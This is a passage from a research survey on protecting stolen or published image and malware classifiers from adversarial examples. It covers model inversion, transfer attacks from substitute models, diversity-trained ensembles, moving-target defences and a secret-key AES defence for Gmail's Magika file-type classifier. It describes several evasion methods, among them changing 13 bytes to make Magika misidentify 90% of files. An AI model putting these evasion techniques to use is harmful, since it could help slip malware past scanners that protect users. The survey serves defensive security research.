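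The owner also has to keep the training data secret. In Neo's tests, the attacker is assumed to have 10% of it, too little to train good versions of their own. For common objects, anyone can collect similar pictures. Even private data can leak, because model inversion attacks can reconstruct training images from the stolen model. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, recovered face photographs at 1.16 to 6.59 times the rates found in standard tests. A thief might also recover some of the hidden pictures, but those belong to a version the owner has already retired, so reconstructed task pictures would be more useful for training substitutes. Smith and colleagues also found that networks with greater adversarial robustness leaked more, so an owner who adds adversarial training to these methods may expose more of the data.

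Finally, replacing the model works only if the attacker has little access to the new version. Query attacks such as HopSkipJumpAttack need no stolen model, and they could succeed sooner by starting from a perturbation that nearly works. Shan and colleagues leave such attacks to other defences, such as Blacklight, which the same research group designed. Adapted attacks have since beaten Blacklight.

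The number of stolen versions matters as well as their secrecy. Combining many models used to take a lot of memory because the attacker computed gradients on all of them at every step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reduces the memory needed by changing which models the attack uses from one step to the next. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), combined attacks work consistently well on convolutional networks but less predictably on transformers. Neo and optimised hidden training both keep the same architecture from version to version, so an owner might benefit from changing the architecture too.

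### Training several different models together

Earlier researchers tried to build groups of networks that no single perturbation could fool. Two versions of the linear cat-and-dog classifier would achieve this if their weights had the same sign at only half the positions. A perturbation computed on one would then push the other's score up as much as down, so the attack would not transfer. Real networks can't easily differ this much, because they all have to recognise the same cats from the same pictures.

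*Learning from Peers* (2025) summarises the main methods for training networks to differ. ADP encourages the networks to assign different probabilities to the classes they do not predict. GAL reduces the overlap between the regions where their adversarial examples lie, and TRS makes their gradients point in unrelated directions while smoothing each network. DVERGE tries to give each network different fragile features. All four methods were meant for networks used together as an ensemble, where one break-in exposes the whole group.

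When Shan and colleagues deployed such networks one at a time instead, TRS survived fewer than one theft on average. The approach also requires the owner to decide in advance how many versions to train. Training eight networks with TRS took more than 16 hours for one pass through the skin cancer or face data. Ding and colleagues cite a 79% transfer rate between pairs of networks in a DVERGE group of five.

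Average transfer between pairs doesn't show how exposed a whole stock of replacements is. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose counting the separate perturbations an attacker needs:

SAR = (smallest number of perturbed inputs that together fool a chosen share of the models) / (number of models)

If two perturbations of a picture are enough to fool 17 of 20 models between them, the SAR for a share of 85% is 2/20, or 0.1. On MNIST digits, networks that differed only in their random starting parameters had a lower SAR than networks with different designs and training data. Training 20 varied networks on labels from one "teacher" network lowered their SAR further, although attacks on each network separately succeeded about as often as before. An owner who only tests replacements one at a time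 would miss this loss of variety.

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells a classifier to many customers, one of whom wants to attack another. Its method changes each copy's parameters without retraining, adding artificial bumps that draw an attack towards errors found only in that copy. In a test with HopSkipJumpAttack on traffic signs, 0.5% of adversarial examples found on one copy worked on another, compared with 6.5% for independently trained copies. Both rates are far below those in Neo's tests, probably because HopSkipJumpAttack stays close to the decision boundary and its examples transfer poorly. The attacker could also only query their own copy, whereas a thief with the parameters might find the bumps and remove them. Protection declines gradually as more buyers combine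 their copies, and *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) addresses this problem.

### Changing the model before anyone steals it

Moving-target defences change the model regularly or choose among several, so an attacker never knows which one will classify an input. *MTDeep* (2017) picks a network at random for each input. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that with only three to six known networks, an attacker may find one example that fools them all. It proposes generating a new group of models on each device instead.

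Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four such defences, including StratDef, which they had designed. Their attacker submitted at most about 1,500 files, used the answers to train four kinds of substitute model, and kept only the altered malware that fooled at least three of them. The highest evasion rate against any defence was about 96% on each of two Android datasets and 42.3% on Windows files, where the attacker could add features but not remove them. StratDef stopped more than 99% of the transferred files on the newer Android data, but attacks that used queries to the service got past it.

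Rashid and Such also submitted each successful file 100 times. Against three of the defences, it succeeded every time, so the changes those defences made did not make repeated attempts independent. Against StratDef, which varies its answers, the average success rate was 95% on one Android dataset, 65.4% on the other and 53% on Windows. Work on the idea continues, for instance in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), which combines the answers of a changing pool of networks.

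### Gmail's replacement classifier

The best evidence from a working service concerns Magika, a classifier that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters, so every attacker had the same access as someone who had stolen the model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes could make Magika misidentify 90% of files without stopping the files from working. With permission, they sent themselves a malicious PDF through Gmail.

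They then looked for a replacement that would differ from the public model. Retraining with new random settings reduced the success of a ten-byte attack from about 90% to 35%, but an attacker who trained several substitutes recovered most of the lost success. Changing the network's design, training the two models to have dissimilar gradients, and secretly shifting which parts of the file the classifier reads all had the same weakness. When the classifier used the last of these defences, attacks crafted against up to 4,096 substitutes at once succeeded more than 90% of the time. These attackers, unlike those in Neo's tests, had plenty of data similar to the owner's. Adversarial training didn't depend on a secret, but it lowered accuracy from 99% to 97% when it covered ten changed bytes, and to below 90% for fifteen.

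The method that worked uses a secret key. Before classification, the system applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each 16-byte block, and the network learns to recognise file types from the scrambled result. Changing one byte then alters the network's input in a way that depends on the key. Attackers who trained 512 substitutes with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has put it into Gmail.

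Having to change fifty bytes does little by itself to stop an attacker, since nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious file and most formats leave room for more than a thousand changes. Someone who steals the private model with its key can also attack it directly. Google could then choose a new key and retrain, much as Neo's owner would choose new hidden pictures, but Nasr and colleagues tested only attackers without the key. They also doubt that the method will suit every task. File types differ so plainly that a network can still tell them apart after scrambling, but scrambling might destroy the subtler patterns in harder tasks.
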